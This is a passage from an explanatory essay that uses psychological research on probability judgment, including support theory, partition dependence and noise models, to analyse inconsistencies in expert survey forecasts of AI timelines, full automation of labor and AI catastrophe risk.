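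The separate contracts were two of three options, and the merged contract was one of three, so traders who relied entirely on the equal split would have produced a gap of 33 percentage points. The average gaps were 27 points for finance, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. Dividing these by 33 gives implied weights on the equal split of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45. These weights are much higher than most of those in the wording experiments, perhaps because the traders had the contracts in front of them the whole time.

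In a second experiment, 456 players bet on basketball playoffs and the football World Cup over several weeks. Their stated probabilities for separate intervals added up to more than those for merged intervals, by a median of 20 points in basketball and 15 in football.

The other two data sets came from real markets. One covered 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*. Prices in these markets leaned towards equal probabilities for all the outcomes on offer. The other covered 6.3 million racehorse starts between 1992 and 2001, and bettors overrated long shots more in races with fewer horses. A pull towards equal probabilities would produce this pattern. With a λ of 0.2, a horse with a true 5% chance looks like it has an 8% chance in a field of five, but 6% in a field of eleven.

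Bettors may have other reasons to like long shots, and no one assigned the horses to fields at random. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that a specialized theory could explain any one of their results, but argue that none of the alternatives explains all four.

### Counting categories or weighing evidence

Support theory also predicts that separate contracts will cost more in total than a merged one, so the laboratory market results don't distinguish between the two accounts. Some of the expert results reported earlier are just as ambiguous. For example, an equal split would give "all other problems" 25% on the pruned fault trees and the same causes 57% on the full tree. Students' answers rose by a similar amount.

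In the partition model, adding any option to a list can shift the probabilities, while in support theory the option must also bring some evidence to mind. For example, a fan might have a support of 60 for the champions of a tournament and 40 for "another team". The organizers then list three amateur teams as separate options, all of which the fan knows are hopeless. Seeing their names gives the fan no new reason to doubt the champions, so under support theory the champions should stay at about 60%. In the partition model with a λ of 0.3, the champions fall from 57% to 48% because the number of options has risen from two to five.

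Suppose the organizers keep two options but change "another team" to "another team, such as last year's runners-up". If the fan had forgotten how good the runners-up were, support theory predicts that the fan will now give the champions a lower probability, while an explanation based only on the number of options predicts no change.

The questions about Sunday also distinguish between the accounts. Neither wording lists the days, so neither is an unpacked version of the other. Support theory allows the two wordings to produce different answers because they are different descriptions, but it gives no reason to expect the higher probability from the two-outcome wording.

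### Why the two answer formats give different dates

Partition dependence is an obvious possible explanation for the survey's other inconsistency, between answer formats. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

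The fixed-years format suggests two outcomes, arrival by the named year or not, which would pull answers towards 50%. The typical fixed-probabilities respondent answered 5, 20 and 50 years, and the gamma curve fitted to those answers earlier gives HLMI a probability of about 24% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 80% within 40. With a λ of 0.3, those become 32%, 50% and 71%. The curve is flatter but still crosses 50% at 20 years, because a pull towards 50% doesn't change a probability that is already 50%. The same holds for an average over many respondents. A two-way split would therefore make the 10% date earlier and the 90% date later, but it can't double the median wait.

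An equal split over time doesn't fit either. The years in the HLMI question create four intervals: the first 10 years, the next 10, the 20 after that, and everything later, including never. With a quarter of the probability in each, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% after 20 years. An equal split could therefore pull a 17-year wait up towards 20 years, but not to 34.

The FAOL answers are even further from an equal split. The median respondent in the fixed-years format gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, while an equal split across the four intervals would give 75%. Even someone whose evidence implied a zero chance would answer 75% × λ, so an answer of 10% means λ is at most about 0.13. For a two-way split, λ is at most 0.2.

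The explanation could still work if people divided time differently. For example, if they spread the probability evenly over the next hundred years and gave that even split a weight of 0.6, the typical respondent's 20-year wait would become a calculated 34 years. But the survey doesn't mention a century, and 0.6 is higher than any weight in the wording experiments. If researchers can choose the categories after seeing the answers, partition dependence can fit almost any date.

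Research on eliciting probability distributions suggests instead that the difference comes from the task itself, because people may approach the two formats differently even though they are logically equivalent. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found differences between the formats in every forecasting question in the 2016 survey and in their pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had documented such differences but gave them no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

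The ranges people produce themselves tend to be too narrow. The programming students, for example, often finished outside the ranges they had given. Narrowness alone would not explain the AI dates, because it moves the 10% and 90% points towards the median without moving the median.

Anchoring would produce earlier medians in the fixed-probabilities format than in the fixed-years format if respondents answer in the order in which the questions are usually written. In the fixed-probabilities format, they begin with the number of years until a 10% chance of HLMI, which is small, and may not add enough to it for 50%, so the median comes out early. In the fixed-years format, they begin with the chance of HLMI within 10 years, which is low for most people, and may not raise it enough for 20 and 40 years, so the median comes out late. Nobody appears to have tested this on the survey, but it would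 be easy to do by reversing the order for half the respondents. If anchoring is the cause, the gap between the formats should shrink or change direction when the order is reversed.

### Little bearing on tasks and occupations

The difference between formats can't explain why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI, because the gap appears in both. The two milestones also have nearly the same answer options, so equal splits would pull both sets of answers towards the same figures and should narrow the gap.

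Counting could still matter if people in the FAOL group used the five occupations they had just considered as categories, even though these weren't answer options. Someone who counts full automation as one outcome, and each of the five jobs remaining unautomated as another, has six categories. Splitting the probability evenly then gives full automation 1/6 instead of 1/2. These outcomes aren't mutually exclusive, since several jobs could remain unautomated at once, but a person making a rough count might not notice.

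With a λ of 0.3, this would lower the probability of FAOL by 10 percentage points in every year. FAOL would then reach 50% when HLMI reaches 60%, in about 2056 on the simple curve for 2023. With a weight of 0.47, the highest in Ding and Feldman's results, the date would be about 2064, compared with 2116 in the survey.

Individual answers also seem inconsistent with a strong pull toward an equal split. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the FAOL probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and one, where few answers would fall if respondents relied heavily on that split.

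## When listing parts has no effect or the reverse effect

Support theory's explanation of the late dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) relies on the theory's main assumption, that a list of parts never has less support than the general phrase it replaces. Some experiments contradict this assumption, and some psychologists explain totals above 100% without the concept of support.

### Weak examples lower the judged probability

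*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of a category did not change its judged probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although both phrases cover every disease. This is superadditivity, the opposite of what support theory predicts.

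*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports the numbers from an earlier study with a similar design. In it, 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States read eight short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves playing with her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate either "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets". A child like Sarah might well hate tarantulas but is unlikely to hate horses.

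The average probability was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one such as horses. Compared with no example, atypical examples multiplied the odds by 0.63 (calculated from these averages), whereas the earlier experiments with experts gave multipliers of 1.7 to 3.0. The drop was statistically significant, although the researchers discarded one of the eight descriptions because students rated its examples the opposite way from what the researchers expected.

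Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people interpret descriptions narrowly. They read a general phrase as its typical members, and a list mainly as the members it names. Named examples can therefore replace the ones people would have thought of themselves. Naming typical examples leaves the judged probability unchanged, while naming atypical ones lowers it when the evidence for them is weak and raises it when the evidence is strong.

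This also fits some of the results that favor support theory. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked how likely it was that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The median answer was higher when the question mentioned a not-guilty verdict and a hung jury, perhaps because many people had forgotten about hung juries. But such increases are not reliable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues repeatedly failed to find them in their own studies, and they report that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted an increase in three comparisons and found it in two.

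The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked Italians how likely a businessman was to travel to a European city in the next month. Some read a list of similar cities (Warsaw, Budapest and Prague), and others read a more varied list (Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki). Across four experiments with 1,115 people, varied lists produced higher probabilities overall. In the pilot experiment, the average probability given without examples fell between the averages for the two kinds of list. The survey's four named occupations range from truck driver to AI researcher, and this variety may make them more effective than four similar jobs would be.

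### Examples people remember but don't judge

FAOL respondents see the occupations in earlier questions, not in the FAOL question itself. Two other conditions in the 2001 study were closer to this setup. Students spent a minute studying words that included either the typical or the atypical examples, for a later memory test, and then answered the questions without examples. Their average answers were 55.1% and 55.0%, almost the same as the 56.2% from students who had not studied the words.

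The researchers concluded that having an example in memory doesn't change a judgment unless the example is part of what people are judging. This is the most direct evidence so far against the idea that the five occupation questions work like a list, but it isn't decisive. Each condition had only about 30 students, so an effect of five points in either direction could have gone unnoticed (estimated from the published test). FAOL respondents also probably thought harder about the jobs than the students did about words they only had to memorize.

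### Adding evidence and averaging it

A weak example could lower a probability if people average the evidence for the items on a list instead of adding it up. For two items, the support would be

s(B or C) = (s(B) + s(C)) / 2

If the support for "Linda is a journalist" is 60 and the support for "Linda is a realtor" is 10, the 1994 version of support theory gives "a journalist or a realtor" a support of 70. Averaging gives it 35, which is less than the support for "a journalist" alone.

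*Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found in two studies that people very often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts. Participants weren't misreading the phrase as "A or B, but not both", and the pattern of errors was consistent with averaging. The 1994 version of support theory can't produce such errors for possibilities that exclude each other, because adding a part never reduces a sum. The 1997 version allows them because it no longer requires a list to have as much support as its parts added together.

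Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest in the 2001 paper that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they judge by frequencies or reasons. They cite an experiment in which "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", a reversal that did not occur when people judged a randomly selected American. An AI researcher would be adding if they treated each difficult job as a separate reason for delay, but averaging if they judged how closely the named jobs resemble things AI can't do. In the second case, they would find "some occupation still resists" less convincing after reading about truck drivers.

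### Complementary judgments that don't total 100%

Other experiments contradict support theory's basic equation, under which the judged probabilities of two complementary hypotheses always total 100%. In 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, reported conditions in which the total falls below 100%. It can happen when people see little evidence for either possibility. For example, someone who has to say whether the first of two obscure rivers is the longer one may know nothing in its favor and answer 40%. Someone else may give the second river 40% for the same reason. (The example is invented.)

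Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001), in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%. They concluded that people treat the focal hypothesis differently from its alternative, and revised the equation to allow for this. The revised equation predicted people's probability judgments from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original did.

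An extreme case shows how one rule can produce both kinds of total. Suppose people compare the evidence for the focal hypothesis with a fixed standard, c, and ignore the evidence for the alternative:

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + c)

Let c be 30. If both hypotheses have a support of 20, each gets 40%, for a total of 80%. If both have a support of 60, each gets 67%, for a total of 133%.

Respondents to the AI survey judge how likely FAOL is to arrive, so the alternative is always that some occupation still resists automation. If they followed this extreme rule, listing obstacles would not change their forecasts, because it would affect only the side they ignore. They probably give the alternative some attention, but the less they give it, the weaker the effect of a list is likely to be. A 10% forecast for FAOL within 50 years also doesn't guarantee that the same researchers would put the chance of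 some occupation still resisting at 90% if asked about that instead.

### How random noise produces excess totals

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts argue that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In the model that Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose, people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. Each time they check a case, there is a small chance, d, that they misread it. If the event happened in a share p of the cases, they correctly count 1 − d of those and wrongly count d of the rest. Their average estimate is therefore

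p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d = p + d − 2dp

This is higher than p for unlikely events and lower than p for likely ones. Now divide the event into n parts that don't overlap. The parts' true probabilities add up to p, but each separate judgment contributes its own d:

sum of the parts = p + nd − 2dp

Subtracting the estimate for the whole leaves an excess of

(n − 1) × d

If n possibilities cover everything, their total is 1 + (n − 2) × d.

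The formula fits all three of Fox's basketball totals well with a single noise level, d. Solving for d gives 23% from the total of 240% for eight teams and 22% from the total of 144% for four divisions. For two conferences, the formula predicts a total of 100%, and the fans' total was 99%.

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking students about the weather in Ireland. The probabilities of "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" should add up to the probability of "cold", but the model predicts an excess of d. Across 66 students, four combinations of this kind had average excesses of 22.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Two other combinations, for which the model predicts an excess of 2d, had average excesses of 48.7 and 52.7 points. Support theory does not predict such regular amounts.

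In some combinations of judgments, the errors should cancel out. For any two events, the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B", should equal zero. This total averaged 0.7 points in an experiment with 83 people and −3.9 points in the one with 66 students. Individual judgments still often broke the rules of probability. In the experiment with 83 people, participants judged "A and B" to be more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases.

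The model does worse on other results already described. It predicts an average estimate of at least d for any event, even one that never happens. The Tel Aviv physicians gave the heart-attack patient a 14% chance of dying during the admission, so d can't have been above 14%. With four outcomes, their total should then have been at most 128%, but it was 164%, with a confidence interval that started at 134% (arithmetic). The murder-suspect experiment is also a problem. The model's total depends only on d and the number of suspects, so evidence incriminating all five suspects should not raise it unless that evidence makes people's memories noisier.

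### Other models based on memory and sampling

Martin Hilbert's noisy-channel account (2012) allows errors when people take in, store and retrieve information. According to Costello and Watts, it assumes that errors are symmetrical around the correct probability and that two complementary hypotheses are equally noisy. It therefore also predicts that estimates for the two hypotheses add up to 100%. Because Hilbert doesn't specify the amount or form of the noise, his account doesn't predict the exact cancellations that Costello and Watts tested.

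In Minerva-DM, a memory model that Dougherty and colleagues published in 1999, people judge how likely an event is by counting the memories that are similar enough to it. Someone judging how often it is icy may also count days that were only frosty. The excess should therefore be larger when the possibilities are easily confused, a prediction that doesn't follow from a fixed rate of random error. Costello and Watts object that such mistakes only raise estimates, so the model can't explain why complementary judgments usually total 100%.

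The formula given earlier for people who draw a few mental samples and then pull the result towards 50% comes from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*. They consider the pull a sensible correction. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut, which knocked it down, shouldn't conclude that every throw will succeed. For most judgments the model gives the same averages as the noise model, with

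d = α / (N + 2α)

A d of 25%, as in the weather experiment, corresponds to only two samples when α is 1 (arithmetic).

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. The noise model predicts that certain combinations of these probabilities will average zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts that they won't when the two events are closely related. Zhu and colleagues tested four such combinations with 59 people, using two pairs of descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted. The sampler was also the best fit to each person's average answers for 40 people, compared with 18 for the noise model.

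A second experiment, with 84 people, gave more mixed evidence. The sampler again fitted most people's averages better, but the noise model fitted more people when the researchers compared the full spread of individual answers and allowed larger samples. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) reports four experiments that compared the noise model with a rival based on the mathematics of quantum theory. Zhu and colleagues report that the noise model matched the data better.

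### Why noise can't explain the late FAOL date

Noise and the Bayesian sampler both pull estimates towards 50%. Like an equal split between two outcomes, this doesn't move a median date. If researchers privately thought FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) equally likely by every date, the two median dates would be the same, even if the FAOL question produced more noise, as long as the noise was unrelated to people's views. These models can therefore explain why separately judged parts add up to too much, but they can't explain a 69-year gap between two median dates or why a single job reaches its 50% point after HLMI.

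Neither model, in its basic form, predicts that listing parts within a single question will change the estimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such effects depend on where people begin their mental search. A question about "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer" starts the search with common kinds of lawyer, which come to mind easily. If it named rare kinds, people would start with cases that are harder to recall and give a lower estimate. This account predicts that typical examples raise the estimate, while Sloman and colleagues predict no change. The 2001 averages of 57.3% and 56.2% fit Sloman and colleagues' prediction better, although they don't rule out a small increase.

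### Easy jobs, hard jobs and the FAOL date

For FAOL, an example is strong if it makes it more convincing that some occupation still can't be automated. Truck driver is a weak example because many AI researchers expect machines to drive trucks fairly soon. Surgeon and AI researcher are strong examples, and so is the hard job that respondents choose themselves. Retail salesperson is less clear.

If people average the evidence or let named examples replace their own, a list of easy jobs should bring the FAOL date forward. Suppose, using invented figures, that for 2060 a researcher has a support of 50 for "every occupation" and 50 for "some occupation still resists", because difficult jobs come to mind. The researcher then gives FAOL a probability of 50%. If the question mentions truck drivers and cashiers, and support for resistance drops to 30, that probability rises to 50/80, or 63%. Under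 support theory, mentioning easy jobs could leave the support for resistance unchanged or increase it, but not reduce it.

The accounts make different predictions about what would happen if the FAOL question itself named some occupations:

| Account | Naming easy jobs | Naming hard jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same date or later | Same date or later |
| Narrow interpretation (Sloman and colleagues) | Earlier | Later only if respondents would not have thought of them |
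| Noise model and basic Bayesian sampler | No change | No change |
| Sampling that starts from the named examples | Earlier | Later |

Naming easy jobs could shorten the forecast wait for FAOL substantially. If it reduced the odds that some occupation still resists automation as much as the atypical examples reduced the odds in the 2001 study, the wait would be about a third shorter on the simple curve used earlier. A 93-year wait would become about 64 years (calculated). This only indicates the scale, because it applies students' answers about subjects like pets to researchers' forecasts about automation.

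The prediction for hard jobs weakens the case for unpacking as an explanation of the existing dates. A researcher who wonders whether any occupation will still resist automation in 2060 probably thinks of difficult jobs without prompting. Respondents are especially likely to have already thought of the job they choose themselves, so asking for it may add little. But the survey's wording, "all occupations", may bring to mind ordinary office and shop work. For someone who thinks of those jobs first, surgery is an atypical example with strong evidence that it will resist automation, so mentioning it should make the date later.

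The prediction for easy jobs fits the dictionary experiment described earlier, in which naming easy steps shortened time estimates. But the FAOL group considered both easy and hard jobs before answering. If the examples influenced their forecasts, the effect of the truck driver example may have partly offset that of the surgeon example, and the published FAOL date reflects only the combined effect.

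## Broad and narrow questions about AI catastrophe

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI also asks how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Respondents give a single probability and no date, so neither curve-fitting nor the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities can affect the result. The answers were still inconsistent in 2022 and 2023, when researchers gave a higher average probability to one route to catastrophe than to catastrophe by any route.

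### Three wordings of one question

Each respondent answers one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The general version asks how likely "future AI advances" are to lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and serious disempowerment of humanity. The control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version, which AI Impacts added in 2023, limits the general question to the next 100 years.

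Both narrower outcomes are part of the general one. If humans die out because they lose control of advanced AI, AI advances have caused their extinction. But AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if people used it to design a weapon. Similarly, AI Impacts points out that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance overall. So neither narrower version should get a higher probability than the general one.

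The table's 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives no figures for the two narrower versions.

| Version | 2022: median / mean (answers) | 2023: median / mean (answers) | 2024: median / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% / 15.7% (149) | 5% / 16.2% (1,321) | 10% / 18.3% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% / 20.5% (162) | 10% / 19.4% (661) | – |
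| Within 100 years | not asked | 5% / 14.4% (655) | – |

The 100-year version followed the rule, with the same median as the general version and a slightly lower mean. The control version broke it in both rounds. Its median was twice the general version's, and its mean was 4.8 percentage points higher in 2022 and 3.2 points higher in 2023.

### How naming a cause could raise the answer

Unlike full automation of labor (FAOL), a catastrophe needs only one route, so naming a route should make it seem more likely. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" may think of better translation software and find extinction far-fetched. The phrase "human inability to control" suggests how it could happen. The 100-year version is longer but names no additional cause, and its answers were no higher, so extra detail alone doesn't seem to raise estimates.

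Support theory allows conjunction errors like this one but doesn't predict them, and the same is true of the late dates for surgeons and AI researchers. Let A be catastrophe from AI advances, B catastrophe from inability to control AI, and C catastrophe from AI in any other way. The theory does predict that separate judgments of B and C will add up to at least as much as the judgment of A. The survey didn't ask about C, but a probability can't be negative, so in 2023 B and C would have totaled at least the 19.4% given for B, compared with 16.2% for A. If the difference between the groups is real, this is subadditivity, whatever researchers would have said about C.

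Naming loss of control might add little if researchers already think of it when they read the general version. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the exact wording of that version and asked them to choose the most likely main cause from four options. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers. Language models learn from human writing, so this may reflect how people usually write about extinction from AI.

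If researchers make the same association, the general and control versions describe almost the same outcome to them. Consistent answers to the two would then be nearly equal, and control wording that raised estimates even slightly could reverse their order. The models' choices are only indirect evidence about researchers, because the models chose from a ready-made list and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources.

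### Chance, rounding and other readings

Different people answered each version. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. When answers vary this much, two random groups can have noticeably different averages by chance.

The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. In 2022, with only about 150 people in each group, the gap between the control and general means was 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. In 2023 the gap was 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (arithmetic). The gap was also in the same direction in both rounds, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

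The doubled median is less impressive than it looks. Respondents could enter any number, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard, but people like round numbers. If many answer exactly 5% or 10% and few choose anything in between, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

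Depending on the version of the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 10% or more. The 51.4% figure must belong to the control version, because only its median reached 10%. The control version's share was therefore at most about ten percentage points higher than the general version's, and that difference was enough to double the median.

Rounding is a poor explanation for the difference in means, since people round down as well as up. Answers to the control version also varied more, with the middle half covering 29 points instead of 19. This suggests that much of the increase came from high answers, rather than from most people adding a point or two.

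Some respondents may also have read the control version as assuming that advanced AI will exist, because it mentions "future advanced AI systems", while the general version leaves open how far AI will advance. Others may have given higher answers because they mainly judged how likely humans are to lose control, and paid less attention to whether that would cause extinction. Nobody appears to have tested for either reading, but asking respondents to think aloud could reveal both.

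### What happened in 2024

In the 2024 survey, the mean was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three versions combined, based on 1,489 answers. The similarity of these means doesn't show that the gap has disappeared. In 2023, the combined mean was 16.6% (calculated from the table), only 0.4 points above the mean for the general version, because the low answers to the 100-year version offset most of the high answers to the control version.

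Suppose that in 2024, as in 2023, about half the respondents answered the general version and a quarter answered each of the others. The two narrower versions must then have averaged about 18.1%. Both could have been close to 18.1%, or the control version could have been 20% and the 100-year version 16.2%. The figures Portfolio reports fit either case, so they don't show whether researchers still considered the narrower outcome more likely.

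Rounding also exaggerated the change in the general version's median, which doubled from 5% to 10% between the two surveys although the mean rose by only 2.1 points.

### Extinction as one outcome on a list

Another question in the survey provides a different test because it lists the alternatives to catastrophe. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, then divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). In 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9.0% and the median was 5%.

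That average should probably have been higher than the 16.2% for the general version. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and could include other disasters. Assuming that HLMI exists should also raise the risk, unless researchers think AI is more dangerous if it never reaches that level. The difference of 7.2 points is more than twice the gap between the control and general versions. With 2,704 answers to the longer question, it is far too large to be due to chance.

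Support theory predicts a difference in this direction. The general question packs the alternative into one phrase, that no such catastrophe happens. The HLMI question unpacks it into better outcomes, which should lower the probability of the worst one. Based on the average answers, the odds of catastrophe were about half as high when the question listed the alternatives, which is similar to the effects found in physicians. Partition dependence also predicts this direction, because the HLMI question has more options.

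The 2022 results are much less supportive. The averages that year were 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the 2023 survey, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions and recruited from more conferences, so the larger difference in 2023 may have causes unrelated to listing the alternatives.

Grace and colleagues regard the answers to the broad and narrow questions as close. They suggest that researchers who give some probability to "extremely bad" outcomes mostly have extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. The medians support this, but the 2023 means don't fit it well, because they are higher for extinction or permanent disempowerment than for "extremely bad" outcomes, which include both.

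Unlike the HLMI and FAOL questions, these two went to the same people, with each participant answering the question about HLMI's outcomes and one of the three about extinction. The data are public, so anyone could count how many participants gave extinction a higher probability than all "extremely bad" outcomes combined. That would show inconsistency within a person's own answers, which averages from separate groups can only suggest.

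### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. Its forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This is lower than most of the survey's averages, but the survey's questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The tournament's forecasters disagreed too. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, differed from subject experts by about a factor of ten.

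A fair test for subadditivity has to add up each person's own forecasts for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes, and compare the sum with that person's forecast for extinction from any cause. Adding the group's median for each cause and comparing the sum with its median for any cause can mislead, because medians don't have to add up even when every forecaster is consistent. In an invented example, three people give AI 1%, 2% and 9%, and give all other causes together 9%, 2% and 1%. Their totals are 10%, 4% and 10%, so the median total is 10%, but the median for each part is 2%, and the two parts sum to only 4%.

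The form of the question mattered far more in a closely related study by some of the tournament's researchers than in the AI survey. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who have more quantitative training. Still, someone who has just seen odds of one in a million may no longer consider 5% small.

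### Twenty-four risks that overlap

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 risks from AI over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm could fall far short of extinction. Examples were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

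The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if AI development continued as usual. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average probability, 21.5%, and competition between developers or states averaged 16.6%. The 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, which would be impossible if only one of the risks could cause a catastrophe.

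But a single catastrophe can belong to several categories. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the attack counts under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. If a company released the system too early to beat a rival, the attack could count under competition as well. For any two risks A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

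so the sum of the separate probabilities exceeds the probability of at least one catastrophe by exactly the overlap. That excess isn't an error.

The categories could overlap a lot or a little. If all 24 described the same possible catastrophes, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%, the highest single figure. If 18 of them were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (arithmetic). An expert could consistently give either overall figure, so a total of 180% can't show subadditivity. According to GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers also warn against combining the probabilities into one overall figure.

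The five levels of harm may also have affected the answers. An equal split gives each level 20%, so an expert who gives that split a weight of 0.25 would assign a 5% chance of catastrophe even to a risk whose evidence implied none. In a second scenario, where governments and companies take practical precautions, the average chance of catastrophe was still above 5% for each of the 24 risks. The experts may have had good reasons for this, but leaning towards an equal split would also raise the lowest answers. Repeating the study with fewer levels of harm could show how much of the 5% comes from the scale.

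The AI survey's general and control versions avoid the problem of overlap because one outcome contains the other. Researchers could test subadditivity more fully by dividing extinction or disempowerment from AI by main cause, so that each possible catastrophe belongs to only one category. Three random groups would each judge the probability of one category (loss of control, deliberate misuse or all other causes), and a fourth would answer the general version. If the first three averages added up to more than the fourth, overlap couldn't be the reason. A fifth group could answer a single question that lists all the causes. This would test whether listing causes changes a single overall judgment, as the unpacking explanation for the late FAOL dates requires.

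## Other explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations

Respondents give a much later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the researchers who run the survey don't know why. Besides the effect of thinking through specific occupations, which is close to the unpacking hypothesis, Grace and colleagues suggested three other causes in their 2024 preprint. Respondents might have expected major disruption to science, pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or estimated when AI would be adopted instead of when it would be feasible. The last two ideas came from testing the questions.

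Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 journal version. They say that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, and that the condition about disruption and the earlier questions about occupations may matter. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they were still unsure of the reason after the 2024 survey, but thought different definitions and wordings might contribute.

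### How much of the gap comes from the statistics

If the analysis created part of the gap, these explanations would need to account for less of it. The table shows the 2023 answers before curve fitting, as Adamczewski tabulated them. The first three rows come from the fixed-probabilities format and the rest from the fixed-years format.

| Answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
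| Median years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years, mean / median | 18.3% / 10% | 6.0% / 0% |
| Chance within 20 years, mean / median | 34.7% / 30% | 12.3% / 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL), mean / median | 54.6% / 50% | 24.7% / 10% |

The chances within 10 and 20 years give the cleanest comparison because both groups considered the same years. Calculated from the means, the odds of HLMI were 3.5 times the odds of FAOL within 10 years and 3.8 times within 20. The last row compares different years only because AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier survey for consistency. Respondents in that row gave FAOL less than half the probability of HLMI, even with ten more years.

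So the gap is in the answers, but its size in years depends heavily on extrapolation. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and their average probability for FAOL within 50 years was only 25%. If a respondent gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and 10% within 50, a gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 160 years. A curve that keeps the yearly chance at its average for years 20 to 50 fits the same answers equally well, but reaches 50% after about 260 years (both calculated).

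Both curves also treat FAOL as certain to happen eventually. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it never will has no date by which they give it a 50% chance, but they may give the same three answers as someone who expects it in 160 years. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years, and their answers don't show how likely they thought it was after that. In the other format, people could write "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years.

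The average curves are least reliable for the most distant dates. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the average probability of HLMI reaches 20%, 50% and 80% in 2031, 2047 and 2110, while that of FAOL reaches them in 2051, 2110 and 2843. The wait for FAOL is about 3.5 times as long at the first two points and more than nine times as long at the third. Few respondents are likely to have had a date like 2843 in mind. Even around the median, the FAOL curve rises by only half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, so a five-point change in the average would move the date by roughly a decade.

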